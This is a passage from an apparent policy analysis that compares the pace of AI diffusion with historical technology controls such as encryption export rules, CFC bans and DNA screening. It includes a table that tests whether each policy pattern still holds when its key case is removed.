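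AI also moves faster than anything else in the table. Governments took about eight years to agree on export rules for intrusion software and put them into American law. If followers trail the leaders by four to seven months, they could have caught up 14 to 24 times in that period. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a related complaint that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

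But some responses in the earlier cases were fast. Most of the web servers exposed to FREAK were fixed within a week, and Anthropic trained its new classifier in less than three weeks. Writing rules and replacing equipment took years, but changing software that somebody still controlled took days or weeks. A faster pace therefore weakens rules that name a fixed capability more than rules that apply to whoever is ahead.

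### Leaving out one case at a time

A pattern that depends on one unusual case is a poor guide to AI. The table shows what happens to each main pattern when its most important case is removed.

| Pattern | Main support | What is left without the most important case |
|---|---|---|
| Access restrictions delay determined users but seldom stop them | Encryption, research papers, precursors | Two strong cases, whichever one goes |
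| Rules on selling reach followers | Generic drugs, CFC trade bans, Remote ID | Without generics, the trade bans and a drone rule that police seldom use |
| Features last when nobody bothers to remove them | Weak ciphers, banknote detection, phenylephrine | Two clear examples, whichever one goes |
| Voluntary safeguards can last for decades | Banknote detection, DNA screening | Without banknotes, screening that smaller suppliers do unevenly |
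| Detection matters more than punishment | CFC-11, drug inspections | Without CFC-11, more violations found but no proof of less harm |
| Others use the delay to build lasting protection | The protein-design flaw | Very little |

Without the encryption case, the evidence would still weigh against access restrictions, because the cases of research papers and precursors support the same conclusion. Leaving out the Montreal Protocol would weaken the opposing view more, since most of the evidence for detection comes from that case.

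The last row matters most for AI because the argument for slowing followers by a few months depends on defenders using that time. Only the protein-design researchers clearly did so. They knew exactly which flaw to fix and had a small group of DNA suppliers willing to fix it.
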